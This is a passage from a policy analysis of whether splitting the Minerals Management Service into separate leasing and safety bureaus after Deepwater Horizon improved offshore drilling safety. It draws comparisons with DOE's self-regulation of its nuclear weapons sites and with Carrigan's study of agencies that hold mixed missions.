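Many of MMS's rules incorporated technical standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. Regulators often borrow industry standards because the engineers who write them know the equipment. But the Safety Oversight Board doubted that the bureau had enough experts to judge which standards were good enough. According to *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, MMS also halved how often companies had to test blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

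MMS had also tried to write stricter rules and failed. Under several administrations, it proposed requiring each company to run a documented safety management program covering both staff and contractors. Companies objected, and the requirement did not take effect until after the spill. MMS also proposed fuller accident reporting, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no duty to report near misses. The National Commission noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

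In both cases, MMS wanted the stricter rule but gave way to outside pressure. It lacked independence from the industry and the White House, and separating safety from leasing within the same department would not necessarily have made it independent of either.

### Pressure on environmental reviewers

The evidence for conflicting missions is strongest in environmental review. Some of the bureau's environmental specialists told the Safety Oversight Board's investigators that managers had changed or played down their findings to speed up approvals. Several said their managers expected every review to end in a "green light". Some employees' performance plans and bonuses reportedly depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals. This is almost exactly the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The evidence comes from some employees' accounts, though, and the board itself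 wrote only of an "apparent emphasis" on leasing and permits that might create an imbalance.

MMS considered the environmental effects four times for the Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* lists two full impact statements, a shorter assessment, and a "categorical exclusion" for BP's exploration plan. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip a new study for a type of project that it expects to have no significant effects. Conflicting missions may not fully explain why MMS used one here, since the law gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

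The earlier studies did not make up for the missing review. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010), a commentary on an environmental law blog, points out that MMS had discussed deepwater blowouts thoroughly in one assessment but had not used that discussion in its later impact statements. While MMS was exempting the exploration plan from study, it was reviewing a spill response plan in which BP gave a worst case of up to 162,000 barrels a day. That was nearly three times the rate of the actual spill, which released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, or roughly 56,000 a day.

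In its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010), the White House Council on Environmental Quality reviewed these procedures and advised the bureau to stop assuming that a catastrophic spill was unforeseeable. Companies had reported losing control of a well in the Gulf 79 times between 1996 and 2009, though never with consequences on the scale of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

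### What did MMS approve at the Macondo well?

On April 20 the rig's crew was sealing the well so that the rig could leave and BP could return later to produce oil. BP planned to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the seafloor, much deeper than usual. The crew would first have to replace the heavy drilling mud above that depth with lighter seawater, which would leave less weight holding down the oil and gas until the plug was in place.

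MMS approved the plan. The agency's rules allowed an unusual procedure if it was at least as safe as the normal one. According to a chapter reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), the National Commission could not establish what, if anything, the approving official had done to check this. Like BP, MMS had concentrated on the well's initial design and paid far less attention to decisions made during drilling. The commission attributed this partly to narrow regulations and partly to the staff's lack of training and procedures.

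MMS left other important steps entirely to the companies. It did not require a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew ran one anyway but misread the result. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement at the bottom of the well, and that cement failed to hold back the oil and gas.

MMS also did little to check BP's preparations for a spill. Staff who reviewed response plans in the Gulf mostly made sure that each required section was present. They did not regularly check the worst-case figures, and inspectors did not verify that contractors' equipment existed.

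The National Commission identified nine decisions that had increased the risk of a blowout. Each had a less risky alternative, and seven saved time. MMS had approved only one of them, the depth of the plug. BP, the cement supplier Halliburton, or the rig owner Transocean made the other decisions. A regulator responsible only for safety would not have reviewed most of them under the same rules. It might have written broader rules, but the companies that had blocked MMS's proposals would have opposed those too.

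### Order 3299 and the temporary bureau

Salazar first announced a plan to separate safety from the rest of MMS. About a week later, on May 19, he signed Order 3299, which also split off revenue collection. A 1950 reorganization plan allowed him to move functions within the department without a vote in Congress. He expected 700 of the agency's 1,700 employees to go to leasing, 700 to revenue and 300 to safety (Snow, 2010, *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS*). The safety bureau would start with about 18% of the staff, almost the same share that the AEC's regulators had before 1974.

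Some senators wanted Salazar to go further. Barbara Boxer of California asked him to consider moving safety out of MMS completely, because otherwise its culture of "good old boys and girls" might survive. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wanted each new agency to have its own statute and a director confirmed by the Senate. Others suggested that Salazar consult the NRC. He agreed that Congress should establish the agency by law and that the Senate should confirm its director.

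On June 18, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar amended Order 3299 and, in a separate order, abolished MMS and transferred its work to a temporary bureau, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), under a new director, Michael Bromwich. Revenue collection moved out first, on October 1, 2010. *FY 2012 Budget BOEM* (2011), the Department of the Interior's testimony to Congress the following March, called this a "crucial first step" because the revenue office now had an entirely separate chain of command. Leasing and safety stayed together for another year; the department said it wanted to keep permitting from halting.

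During that year BOEMRE tightened the rules. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, BOEMRE required a professional engineer to certify drilling programs and blowout preventers, and it required companies to run safety management programs. MMS had tried for years to make safety programs mandatory, and BOEMRE did it within months of the spill, while it still had both jobs. The disaster had weakened the opposition before the reorganization could have had any effect.

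Salazar amended Order 3299 again on August 29, 2011. The Department of the Interior's *Order No. 3299, Amendment No. 2* (2011) includes the temporary exception for offshore wind. On October 1, BOEMRE split into BOEM and BSEE, and Bromwich stayed on temporarily to run BSEE.

The division left some safety-related decisions with the leasing bureau. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar, Bromwich Announce Next Steps in Overhaul of Offshore Energy Oversight* (2011) assigned drilling permits and inspections to the safety bureau, BSEE, but exploration plans and environmental analysis to the leasing bureau, BOEM. If another company submitted a plan like BP's, BOEM would still decide how much environmental study it needed.

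### Was the decision too quick?

Salazar ordered the split about three months before the White House review of environmental procedures and eight months before the National Commission reported. The same month, he asked the Interior Department's inspector general to find out what was wrong with MMS's regulation, which led to the inspector general's office producing *A New Horizon*. He already had earlier reports on misconduct, but those mostly concerned gifts and contracts. Carrigan's chapter in *Reform in Real Time* links the breakup to public and political attitudes during the spill.

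In the House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), Republican staff complained that Salazar had announced the breakup within a month and ignored important recommendations. They also accused the department of continuing its temporary ban on deepwater drilling by other means. Before the spill, a drilling permit usually took two weeks. After Salazar lifted the ban in October 2010, the department issued no new deepwater permits until a federal judge ordered it to act on five applications. But this was a year before the split took effect, when one bureau still handled both leasing and safety, so a dual mandate evidently does not guarantee fast permits after a disaster.

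### What the National Commission wanted instead

The National Commission called Salazar's plan a significant improvement but thought it did not fully protect safety officials from pressure to increase production and revenue. Co-chair William Reilly supported the split but said it was not enough, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011). His fellow co-chair, Bob Graham, said regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules.

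The commission wanted the safety agency to stay inside the Interior Department, so it could coordinate with the leasing office, but to have its own statute and a director with a fixed term. A term of five or six years would outlast the four-year term of the president who appointed the director. The agency would also pay engineers and inspectors on a scale like the NRC's, which might have helped it compete with oil companies for staff.

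| | National Commission, January 2011 | Interior Department, by October 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the safety agency | Its own act of Congress | An order by the secretary |
| Director of the safety agency | An engineer or similar expert, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five or six years | No fixed term and no Senate confirmation |
| Supervision | Independent authority over safety, inside the department | The same assistant secretary as leasing |
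| Funding | Fees from offshore companies | Inspection fees covering about 3% of the budget in early 2011 |
| Environmental science | A division under a chief scientist who reports to the assistant secretary | A chief environmental officer inside BOEM |
| Revenue | A separate office under a different assistant secretary | Done in October 2010 |

The commission also wanted companies to do more to prove they could drill safely. In the deepest water and other high-risk areas, a company would have to submit a safety case for each operation, as in the North Sea. The industry would set up its own institute to inspect its members, much as nuclear companies had done after Three Mile Island. The commission insisted on keeping this institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because a body that lobbied for the industry could not be trusted to concentrate on safety.

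Even this plan would have given the safety agency less independence than Congress gave the NRC in 1974. The agency would have stayed inside a department that also leased the seabed, and the commission did not propose limiting the president's reasons for dismissing the agency's director. *Assessing Progress*, a later review by the former commissioners, found that the department was still carrying out many of their recommendations, though more slowly than in the first year after the spill. Some of the most important recommendations required action by Congress, which never established BSEE by statute or gave its director a fixed term.

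## Did the breakup improve safety in offshore drilling?

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) began work on October 1, 2011, and by early 2026 no other disaster like Deepwater Horizon had occurred in US waters. Serious injuries per hour worked had also fallen. But deaths, fires and losses of well control became more frequent after 2018, and most of the reforms that probably helped did not require breaking up the Minerals Management Service.

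### What else changed after 2010

Several important reforms came before the split. According to the Interior Department's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganization, the temporary bureau that replaced MMS issued rules on certified well designs and safety management, and made companies plan for a worst-case blowout and show that they could get equipment to contain one. It also required district employees to withdraw from work in which they had a conflict of interest.

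Congress increased the safety regulator's funding, though it never adopted the National Commission's proposal to fund the regulator through industry fees. According to BSEE (2025), the average number of inspectors rose from 77 in 2010 to 135 in 2013, and was 126 in 2024. Meanwhile, companies removed more than half of their production platforms. Each inspector therefore had about 11 platforms to cover in 2024, down from 44 in 2010. Total visits to production platforms fell, but visits per platform rose from 1.2 to 1.9 a year.

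On their own initiative, companies also spent billions of dollars on equipment to cap a blown-out well in deep water and set up two nonprofit organizations to maintain it. Capping such a well had taken BP nearly three months in 2010.

All of these changes reached every offshore operator within a few years of each other. No group of companies got the new rules without the new bureau, or the new bureau without the extra inspectors, so comparing companies can't show whether the breakup itself improved safety.

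The reform most likely to have mattered is the requirement that companies run safety and environmental management systems (SEMS). *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies study, calls it potentially the most significant safety reform after the disaster. Companies must analyze the hazards of their operations, write procedures for controlling them, and manage changes to equipment or methods. A later rule required independent auditors to check these systems.

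The audits take place every three years and cover at least 15% of a company's facilities. By 2020 they had found an average of 11 deficiencies at shallow-water operators and 5 at deepwater operators, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). About half arose because companies had not fully carried out their own written policies. Companies must submit a plan to correct each deficiency, but they don't have to look for its root cause.

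### The well control rules

Investigators of the 2010 disaster all found that the blowout preventer had failed. BSEE issued its main response, the well control rule, in 2016. The rule set stricter requirements for blowout preventers and how often companies tested them. It also set a minimum safety margin for drilling and required companies to monitor some operations from shore in real time and to report equipment failures.

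In 2019, under a new administration, BSEE revised the rule to let companies request exceptions to the fixed drilling margin and some of the monitoring requirements. The National Academies describe this as a response to industry proposals for solutions better suited to particular wells, and consider the important reforms still in place. BSEE proposed another revision in 2022, under the next administration, and finalized it in 2023. The proposal included a requirement that companies report blowout preventer failures directly to BSEE. Previously, they could report them to a confidential database instead.

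A bureau with no leasing duties wrote the strict 2016 rule, relaxed it three years later and then revised it again. Separating the bureau from the leasing office evidently did not insulate the rules from elections or the industry. The separation may still have made the 2016 rule easier to write, but MMS's successor had issued its own drilling rules much faster in 2010, soon after the disaster.

### Accident rates

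BSEE has published accident counts, hours worked and wells drilled for 2010 onward. Companies' reports of hours were inconsistent or incomplete before then, so 2010 has to serve as the "before" year, although the disaster makes it a poor one. The rates below are each period's accidents divided by its activity. A serious injury here means an injury or illness that led to days off, restricted work or a job transfer. The figures exclude COVID-19 cases.

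| | 2010 | 2011–14 | 2015–18 | 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million hours worked | 12.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Serious injuries per million hours | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Losses of well control per 1,000 wells started | 8 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Fires per million hours | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Oil spills over one barrel per 100 million hours | 23 | 18 | 23 | 16 |

Only the injury rate improved in every period, although less serious injuries rose sharply in 2022. According to a BSEE presentation quoted by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, that year's total injury rates for production and construction were the highest since 2010, and were still high without the COVID-19 cases.

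Deaths rose after 2018 partly because BSEE counts deaths in helicopter crashes, diving and lifeboat accidents. Other agencies investigate these accidents, and a drilling safety bureau could do little to prevent most of them. Excluding these deaths, there were 11 from 2011 to 2018 and 11 from 2019 to 2024. The rate still doubled, from 1.4 to 2.8 per 100 million hours, because people worked far fewer hours in the second period. But with so few deaths, chance could explain much of the increase.

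Some of the increase in fires reflects fuller reporting. In 2019 BSEE clarified that companies should report even incidents that left only soot, charring or a smell. The agency also attributed part of the increase to small, controlled fires during welding and similar work, and to grease and electrical fires in living quarters. Still, fires kept rising after the clarification, from 118 in 2021 to 160 in 2024 and, according to BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*, 182 in 2025.

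Losses of well control deserve the most attention, since the Deepwater Horizon disaster began with one. The rate fell by half between the first two periods after the split and then tripled. The rate per hour of drilling and well maintenance followed the same pattern. But the totals are small: 5 losses from 2015 to 2018 and 17 from 2019 to 2024, with none in 2024 or 2025.

Only counts are available for the years before 2010. BSEE lists 13 losses of well control in fiscal years 2007 to 2009 and, in later figures, 15 for 2012 to 2014. According to testimony to the Senate Energy Committee five years after the disaster, losses of well control were happening as often as before. One in 2013 caused a fire that burned for more than 72 hours and destroyed a rig, though all 44 workers escaped. Spill counts are harder to compare across years because an older BSEE table, *Incidents on the Outer Continental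 Shelf*, includes only spills of at least 50 barrels before 2012 and at least one barrel afterward.

Leasing and safety were in separate bureaus throughout, so the split alone can't explain why several rates improved until 2018 and then got worse.

Inspectors also recorded fewer violations, down from about 0.69 per visit to a production platform in 2010 to 0.25 in 2024. That could mean platforms became safer or inspectors became more lenient, and the National Academies warn that the number of citations can change with policies and administrations.

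### Fourteen years without a disaster

From 2011 to 2024, spills of more than 50 barrels from operations that BSEE regulated totaled about 21,900 barrels. BP's well released that much in less than ten hours at its average rate in 2010. A single disaster can release more oil than decades of ordinary spills, so avoiding one matters more than anything in the table.

But 14 years is too short to show that the risk fell. MMS existed for 28 years and had one disaster on this scale. Suppose, very roughly, that the risk was therefore one disaster every 28 years and that the breakup did nothing to change it. The chance of getting through the next 14 years without one would be

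e^(−14/28) ≈ 0.61

If the breakup had halved the risk, the chance would be

e^(−14/56) ≈ 0.78

A clean record was likely in both cases, so it favors the second by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. It would take about 84 years without a disaster to make the old risk implausible by the 5% standard that the AEC's consultants used for reactors.

Companies also drilled much less. They started 354 wells in 2012 and 123 in 2024, so there would have been fewer chances for a disaster even if each well had been as dangerous as before. But the remaining platforms in the Gulf were older, averaging 37 years in 2022 compared with 24 in 2010.

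The industry has gone a long time without a major disaster before. After a series of disasters worldwide in the late 1970s and the 1980s, 20 years passed before a major blowout off Australia in 2009 and Deepwater Horizon the next year. The National Academies also caution that falling injury rates don't indicate the risk of a disaster. Safer stairs and cranes protect workers without making a blowout less likely.

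### Stalled reforms at the new bureau

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the new bureaus several times. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) reported that Interior's database had no correction date for about half of the violations its inspectors had found since 2000, so Interior often could not tell whether a company had fixed a dangerous fault. By September 2014, a new system had recorded the outcome of 99% of about 104,000 violations.

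Other problems lasted longer. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), BSEE was still investigating accidents under policies from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. It had hired a consultant in 2012 to assess its oversight and again in 2013 to design enforcement tools, but had not acted on the assessment or used the tools.

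BSEE had also undone one of its own separations. In 2011 it had environmental compliance staff in the regions report to a division chief at headquarters instead of to regional managers, so that managers would give environmental concerns enough weight. In February 2015 it put the same staff back under the regional directors. GAO reviewed the bureau's planning documents and found no clear reason for the change.

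A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) described a failed attempt to inspect the most dangerous platforms more thoroughly. The law requires an annual inspection of every facility, and BSEE wanted to add longer inspections where the risk was highest. It had a national laboratory build a model that ranked platforms by size, recent violations and recent accidents. Experienced staff in the Gulf region said headquarters had hardly consulted them. They would have pointed out that the model ignored changes of ownership and bankruptcies, when companies tend to spend less on maintenance.

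Three of the five platforms BSEE chose for a trial turned out to be idle. Officials called the first inspection a failure. The second took 500 to 600 hours of work, compared with about 100 for an ordinary deepwater platform inspection. BSEE then adopted its regional staff's proposal to bring back "blitz" inspections, a method from the MMS years in which inspectors check one type of risky equipment at many platforms.

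MMS had tested a risk-based plan in 2009, and regional managers had recommended adopting it immediately. Officials reconsidered after the disaster and the new safety management rule. Interior's lawyers eventually decided that the plan did not satisfy the law because it checked only a sample of the equipment at low-risk platforms. Even so, seven years later the single-mission bureau had no working replacement.

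GAO attributed these failures to weak leadership and poor communication, not to the division of MMS. In February 2017, it added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programs.

BSEE eventually fixed much of this. It introduced a formal risk-based inspection program in the Gulf in 2018. GAO's tracking shows that Interior carried out all nine recommendations from the 2016 review and all four from 2017, mostly between 2017 and 2021. By 2021, BSEE had existed for almost ten years. According to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, GAO found that year that the bureau had met all its criteria for the restructuring, after more than 180 actions. Interior's management of oil and gas as a whole stayed on the high-risk list, and GAO's *Federal Oil and Gas* (2025) noted that it was unclear how staff cuts then under way would affect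 the expertise available for oversight.

### The National Academies' assessment

The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) is the fullest outside study of offshore risk since the disaster. Its committee did not have enough data over time to calculate how the risk of a catastrophe had changed, so members used their judgment to rate how well companies and regulators managed 15 elements of risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They concluded that most of the industry was approaching the middle of the scale on most elements, a considerable improvement since 2010.

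The committee listed a regulator focused only on safety among the important reforms. But it attributed the improvement to safety management systems, stricter equipment rules, better data, better training in well control and BSEE's risk-based inspections. A combined agency could have introduced any of these, though it might have been slower or less willing to do so.

The National Academies also wrote that nobody had presented compelling evidence that either MMS or BSEE had "acted inappropriately in its oversight" of the industry. That is hard to reconcile with the gifts to inspectors in Lake Charles, or with the environmental specialists who said their managers had altered findings. But the statement shows that some experts who approved of the new bureau were not convinced by the original argument for it.

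Several weaknesses remained. The committee found no visible, industry-wide commitment to a safety culture. Contractors do at least 80% of the offshore work, but BSEE could enforce the safety management rules only against leaseholders. Christopher Reddy, a Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution scientist who was not on the committee, told reporters he was impressed by how much had improved but thought the problem with safety culture offset it, according to Claims Journal's *Oil Drilling in Gulf Safer, but Concerns Linger, Report Says* (2023).

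### The costs of two bureaus

After the split, a company that wanted to drill had to deal with both BOEM and BSEE. BOEM reviewed the company's plans, and BSEE checked whether the company kept the environmental promises in them. GAO called the two bureaus' responsibilities "closely interconnected", and Interior had to write memoranda and standard procedures to settle who did what.

These agreements had to be kept up to date. In 2015 a consultant reviewed 35 agreements that BSEE had with other agencies and judged that 11 of them significantly or moderately increased the bureau's risks. The worst was an agreement with BOEM on oil and gas reservoirs that cross the boundary with Mexico. By early 2017 BSEE had a plan to update only one of the 11.

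The breakup duplicated some support work. Interior planned an internal investigations unit for each bureau, and each bureau wrote its own workforce plan, though they shared a plan for their computer systems. They also divided responsibility for removing old wells and platforms. BSEE enforced the deadlines, while BOEM decided how much money companies had to guarantee for the work. In 2023 BOEM held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds against estimated removal costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that BOEM had worked on the problem for more than a decade without finishing its changes, and urged both bureaus to complete what they had planned.

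None of these reviews estimated the overall cost of the division, although the Interior Department cited duplication when it reunited the bureaus in 2026. The clearest case of duplicated work in GAO's 2017 review was within BSEE. In 2016 the bureau paid a national laboratory about $600,000 to study environmental risks and gave a group of its own staff the same five objectives, but the two teams communicated little. The most serious dispute over who should make decisions was also within BSEE, between its headquarters and its Gulf office.

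### Standards and audits from the industry

BSEE continued to rely on the American Petroleum Institute (API) for much of its technical knowledge. After the disaster, API wrote or updated more than 250 safety standards. BSEE makes such standards binding by citing them in its regulations, and its 2016 well control rule cited 10 updated industry standards. The safety management rule is based on an API document that was previously voluntary. Because rulemaking is slow, BSEE often enforces an old edition after API has published a new one.

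The industry also created the Center for Offshore Safety, the safety institute that the National Commission had asked for. But companies set it up within API, the lobby group that the commission had wanted to keep it separate from. The National Academies acknowledge that the center is "not fully independent of API", but point out that it belongs to API's technical side, which works separately from the lobbyists. Sharing API's offices and administration also let the center spend more of its money on safety. The center's members account for about 60% of offshore production, and companies can drill without joining.

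The center, a body within API, set up the process for accrediting the auditors who check companies' safety management systems. API also wrote the standard that the auditors apply, and BSEE made both the standard and the use of accredited auditors mandatory. An earlier National Academies committee had preferred that companies use their own trained auditors, so that the companies would take the results more seriously. BSEE chose outside auditors, presumably because the public would trust them more, but it had not developed its own staff of accredited auditors.

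The center's accident figures come from its members, who reported 14 incidents of the most serious type in 2020 and 10 in 2021. These figures are of limited use for judging blowout risk because the category combines worker injuries with failures of well control.

BSEE also paid for an alternative outside the industry, a confidential database called SafeOCS. The federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it and can shield companies' reports from lawsuits and public records requests. By 2022, companies producing about 92% of offshore oil and gas had agreed to share their incident records with it. Reports of failed blowout preventer equipment fell from 995 in 2019 to 389 in 2021, and inspectors or crews found most of the faults while the equipment was not in use. Reporting was less complete for the valves that shut off a producing well in an emergency. The law required companies to report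 every failure of these valves, but the bureau estimated that they left out more than 41% in 2020.

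## What do other regulators show about separating the two roles?

The 1974 act left ERDA to judge the safety of most of the nuclear facilities it ran, including the AEC's former weapons plants. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that the safe operation of noncommercial facilities would be "strictly the responsibility of ERDA". The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited this arrangement in 1977, so the weapons sites' owner was still their only nuclear safety regulator.

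### Self-regulation at the weapons sites

The committee knew in 1974 that radioactive waste was leaking from temporary tanks at AEC sites, and that most of the waste came from weapons work. The committee put future long-term waste storage facilities under the NRC, but not those already in use.

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, became the best-known case. On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it to look for evidence of crimes involving hazardous waste and water pollution. Rockwell International, which ran the plant for DOE, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The agents could act because environmental law, unlike nuclear safety law, gave outsiders some authority over the weapons sites. A federal court had ruled in 1984 that hazardous waste law applied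 to a DOE weapons plant in Tennessee. No outside agency had similar power over how Rocky Flats stored its plutonium or guarded against fires.

Congress had tried a compromise on nuclear safety the year before the raid by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent agency that could investigate the weapons sites and send recommendations to the Energy Secretary. The secretary had to respond to the recommendations but could reject them. The board's pressure had some effect. In the 1990s, for example, the board helped persuade DOE to speed up the removal of spent nuclear fuel from basins near the Columbia River.

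Ten years after its creation, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) argued that Congress had been right not to make it a regulator, mainly because regulation often causes delays, which in the weapons program could harm national security. The board had an interest in the question, since a true regulator might have replaced it. Still, the argument was serious during the Cold War, and it explains why Congress treated nuclear weapons sites differently from power plants.

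### The plan for outside regulation

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the Department of Energy (DOE) would seek outside regulation of worker safety. An advisory committee went further in *Improving the regulation of safety at DOE nuclear facilities* (1995), recommending that, with the Cold War over, existing outside agencies regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. It thought DOE had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny, and that contamination at the sites and the cost of cleaning it up were clear evidence that self-regulation had failed. In 1996 the department accepted a plan to phase out self-regulation over ten years.

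The next secretary, Federico Peña, wanted a trial first, and in late 1997 DOE announced a two-year pilot in which the NRC would simulate regulation at six to ten sites. Congress's auditors at GAO warned in *Department of Energy* (1998) that the NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, now doubted DOE's commitment. The NRC completed pilots at only three sites, in California, Tennessee and South Carolina, and none of the pilots involved weapons facilities.

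In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) told Congress that her agency had found no significant obstacle to regulating similar non-defense facilities. By then a third energy secretary, Bill Richardson, had dropped the plan. He wrote in February 1999 that the pilots had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh the benefits.

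DOE's estimates of what external regulation would cost were weak. Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, examined them for GAO. The department estimated that the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California could move to NRC regulation for a one-time cost of $170,000, but warned that the cost might be $75 million higher. The $75 million was for dismantling two old accelerators, which the laboratory had planned to do anyway. That figure came from a 1992 report, and the laboratory's newer estimate was about half as much. DOE also counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge, although NRC officials had said they would probably not require them.

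Richardson's doubts about the benefits were more reasonable. The NRC said it could license the Berkeley and Oak Ridge facilities immediately, so outside regulation would have changed little there at first. OSHA found 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, but considered that normal for a commercial site of similar size. Dicus thought DOE's rules, when contractors followed them, generally protected people about as well as the NRC's. She expected an outside regulator to enforce the rules more consistently, but a short pilot could hardly test that.

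The NRC did not press for the job. Its staff was at its smallest in 20 years, and Dicus warned that the public would gain nothing overall if work on DOE sites distracted the agency from civilian plants. She wanted Congress to provide the money and staff first.

Congress returned to the question in 2001, when appropriators told DOE to plan how to transfer safety regulation of its ten science laboratories to the NRC and OSHA. DOE responded by planning more studies. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, told Congress that the department already had enough information. The laboratory contractors GAO interviewed all supported outside regulation, as long as DOE reduced its own oversight. They said they could then cut their safety and environmental staff by up to 30%.

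A comparison with NASA suggested that outside regulation might also save the government money. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had outside regulators, one of the 23 people in NASA's site office was a safety and environmental specialist, compared with five of the 15 in DOE's office at Berkeley. A year later, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) still described the department as unusual among federal agencies for regulating its own facilities.

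The plan stalled partly because the department under criticism also collected the cost figures and decided whether they justified a change. The 1974 reorganization had not depended on the AEC in this way, because Congress imposed it by law.

### How fair is the comparison with civilian reactors?

The weapons sites make self-regulation look worse than it might have been elsewhere. Much of the contamination dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when the government was rushing to build bombs and knew less about handling the waste. Chemical plants that extract plutonium also have different hazards from power reactors. Secrecy kept out journalists and citizen groups, who had exposed several of the AEC's mistakes with civilian reactors. An outside regulator would not have solved all of these problems, and some of the worst damage predates the AEC's dual mandate.

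The AEC had a stake in the civilian reactors it licensed, but utilities built them. At weapons plants such as Rocky Flats, DOE owned the facility, set its production goals, wrote its safety rules and decided whether the contractor had followed them. Rocky Flats is therefore better evidence about organizations that judge their own work than about agencies with a dual mandate.

Other countries had found outside regulation workable. GAO asked officials in Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland, and none of these countries let government agencies regulate their own civilian nuclear laboratories. Britain and France also had outside regulators for parts of their nuclear weapons research. British officials said outside regulation had made workers freer to raise safety concerns. Their account is not independent evidence, because they were describing their own system, but it weakens the claim that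 weapons work and outside regulation cannot coexist.

DOE also judged risks that had nothing to do with weapons. In 2000 its Brookhaven laboratory started a particle collider that critics feared had a tiny chance of creating a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. The laboratory had commissioned a safety report, and one model put the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000, according to Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. With seven billion people alive, a risk of exactly that size would mean an expected loss of

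7,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 700,000 lives

The figure was an upper limit, and the physicists who wrote the report later lowered it to 1 in 100,000. Going ahead may well have been the right decision. But federal regulators often act when a private activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, while the law let DOE decide whether its own much higher upper limit was acceptable.

### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

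In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan, a professor of public policy at George Washington University, tested across the federal government whether regulators with other duties usually do worse, a question the history of one department cannot answer. The figures below come from the 2012 dissertation on which he based the book.

From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program. Carrigan used the part of the grade, scored from 0 to 100, that measured whether a program had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score weighted by its programs' funding. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one program of another kind.

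| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the other two groups combined. The standard error, a measure of how much chance could affect this gap, was 3.75 points, so a 95% range for the true difference is

9.04 ± 1.96 × 3.75, or about 2 to 16 points

The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same department. The comparison that matters most here is between mixed agencies and those that only regulate. That gap is 15 points, but it is less certain because there are only 11 pure regulators, and the true difference could be from about 1 to 30 points.

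In mixed agencies, regulatory programs scored about the same as other programs, 49.0 compared with 48.2. This does not fit the usual case against a dual mandate, which predicts that regulatory programs would score worse because the agencies neglect them for their other work. Carrigan looked for another explanation in a survey of federal employees. In mixed agencies, 29% strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in the other groups. This confusion accounted for some, but not most, of the gap in scores between mixed agencies and the others.

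The scores may also have hidden the neglect. Agencies set their goals with the budget office, so an agency that cared little about safety might have chosen easy safety goals and met them.

The scores have other weaknesses. As a review published by the Cato Institute points out, the executive branch was grading its own programs. The graders worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with a conservative reputation did better. An agency as conservative as the Interior Department scored about 11 points higher than one as liberal as the Labor Department, a gap slightly larger than the effect of mixing roles. Carrigan adjusted for this by using experts' ratings of each agency's politics and, separately, by comparing agencies within the same department. The scores also measured everyday performance, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster.

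Carrigan's mixed group is also much broader than agencies with a dual mandate. A regulator that gave out research grants would count, even if it did nothing to promote the companies it regulated. Congress also did not assign duties at random. It may have given several jobs to agencies whose work was already difficult, and those agencies might have scored badly under any structure. Carrigan could not compare the same agency's scores before and after a split, because the budget office did not regrade every program each year.

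Carrigan considered whether past breakups might have distorted his results. If Congress had already split the worst of the mixed agencies, those that remained would be better than average, and mixing roles would do more harm than he found. This is possible, but only if Congress chose the right agencies to split.

### Structure or politics at MMS?

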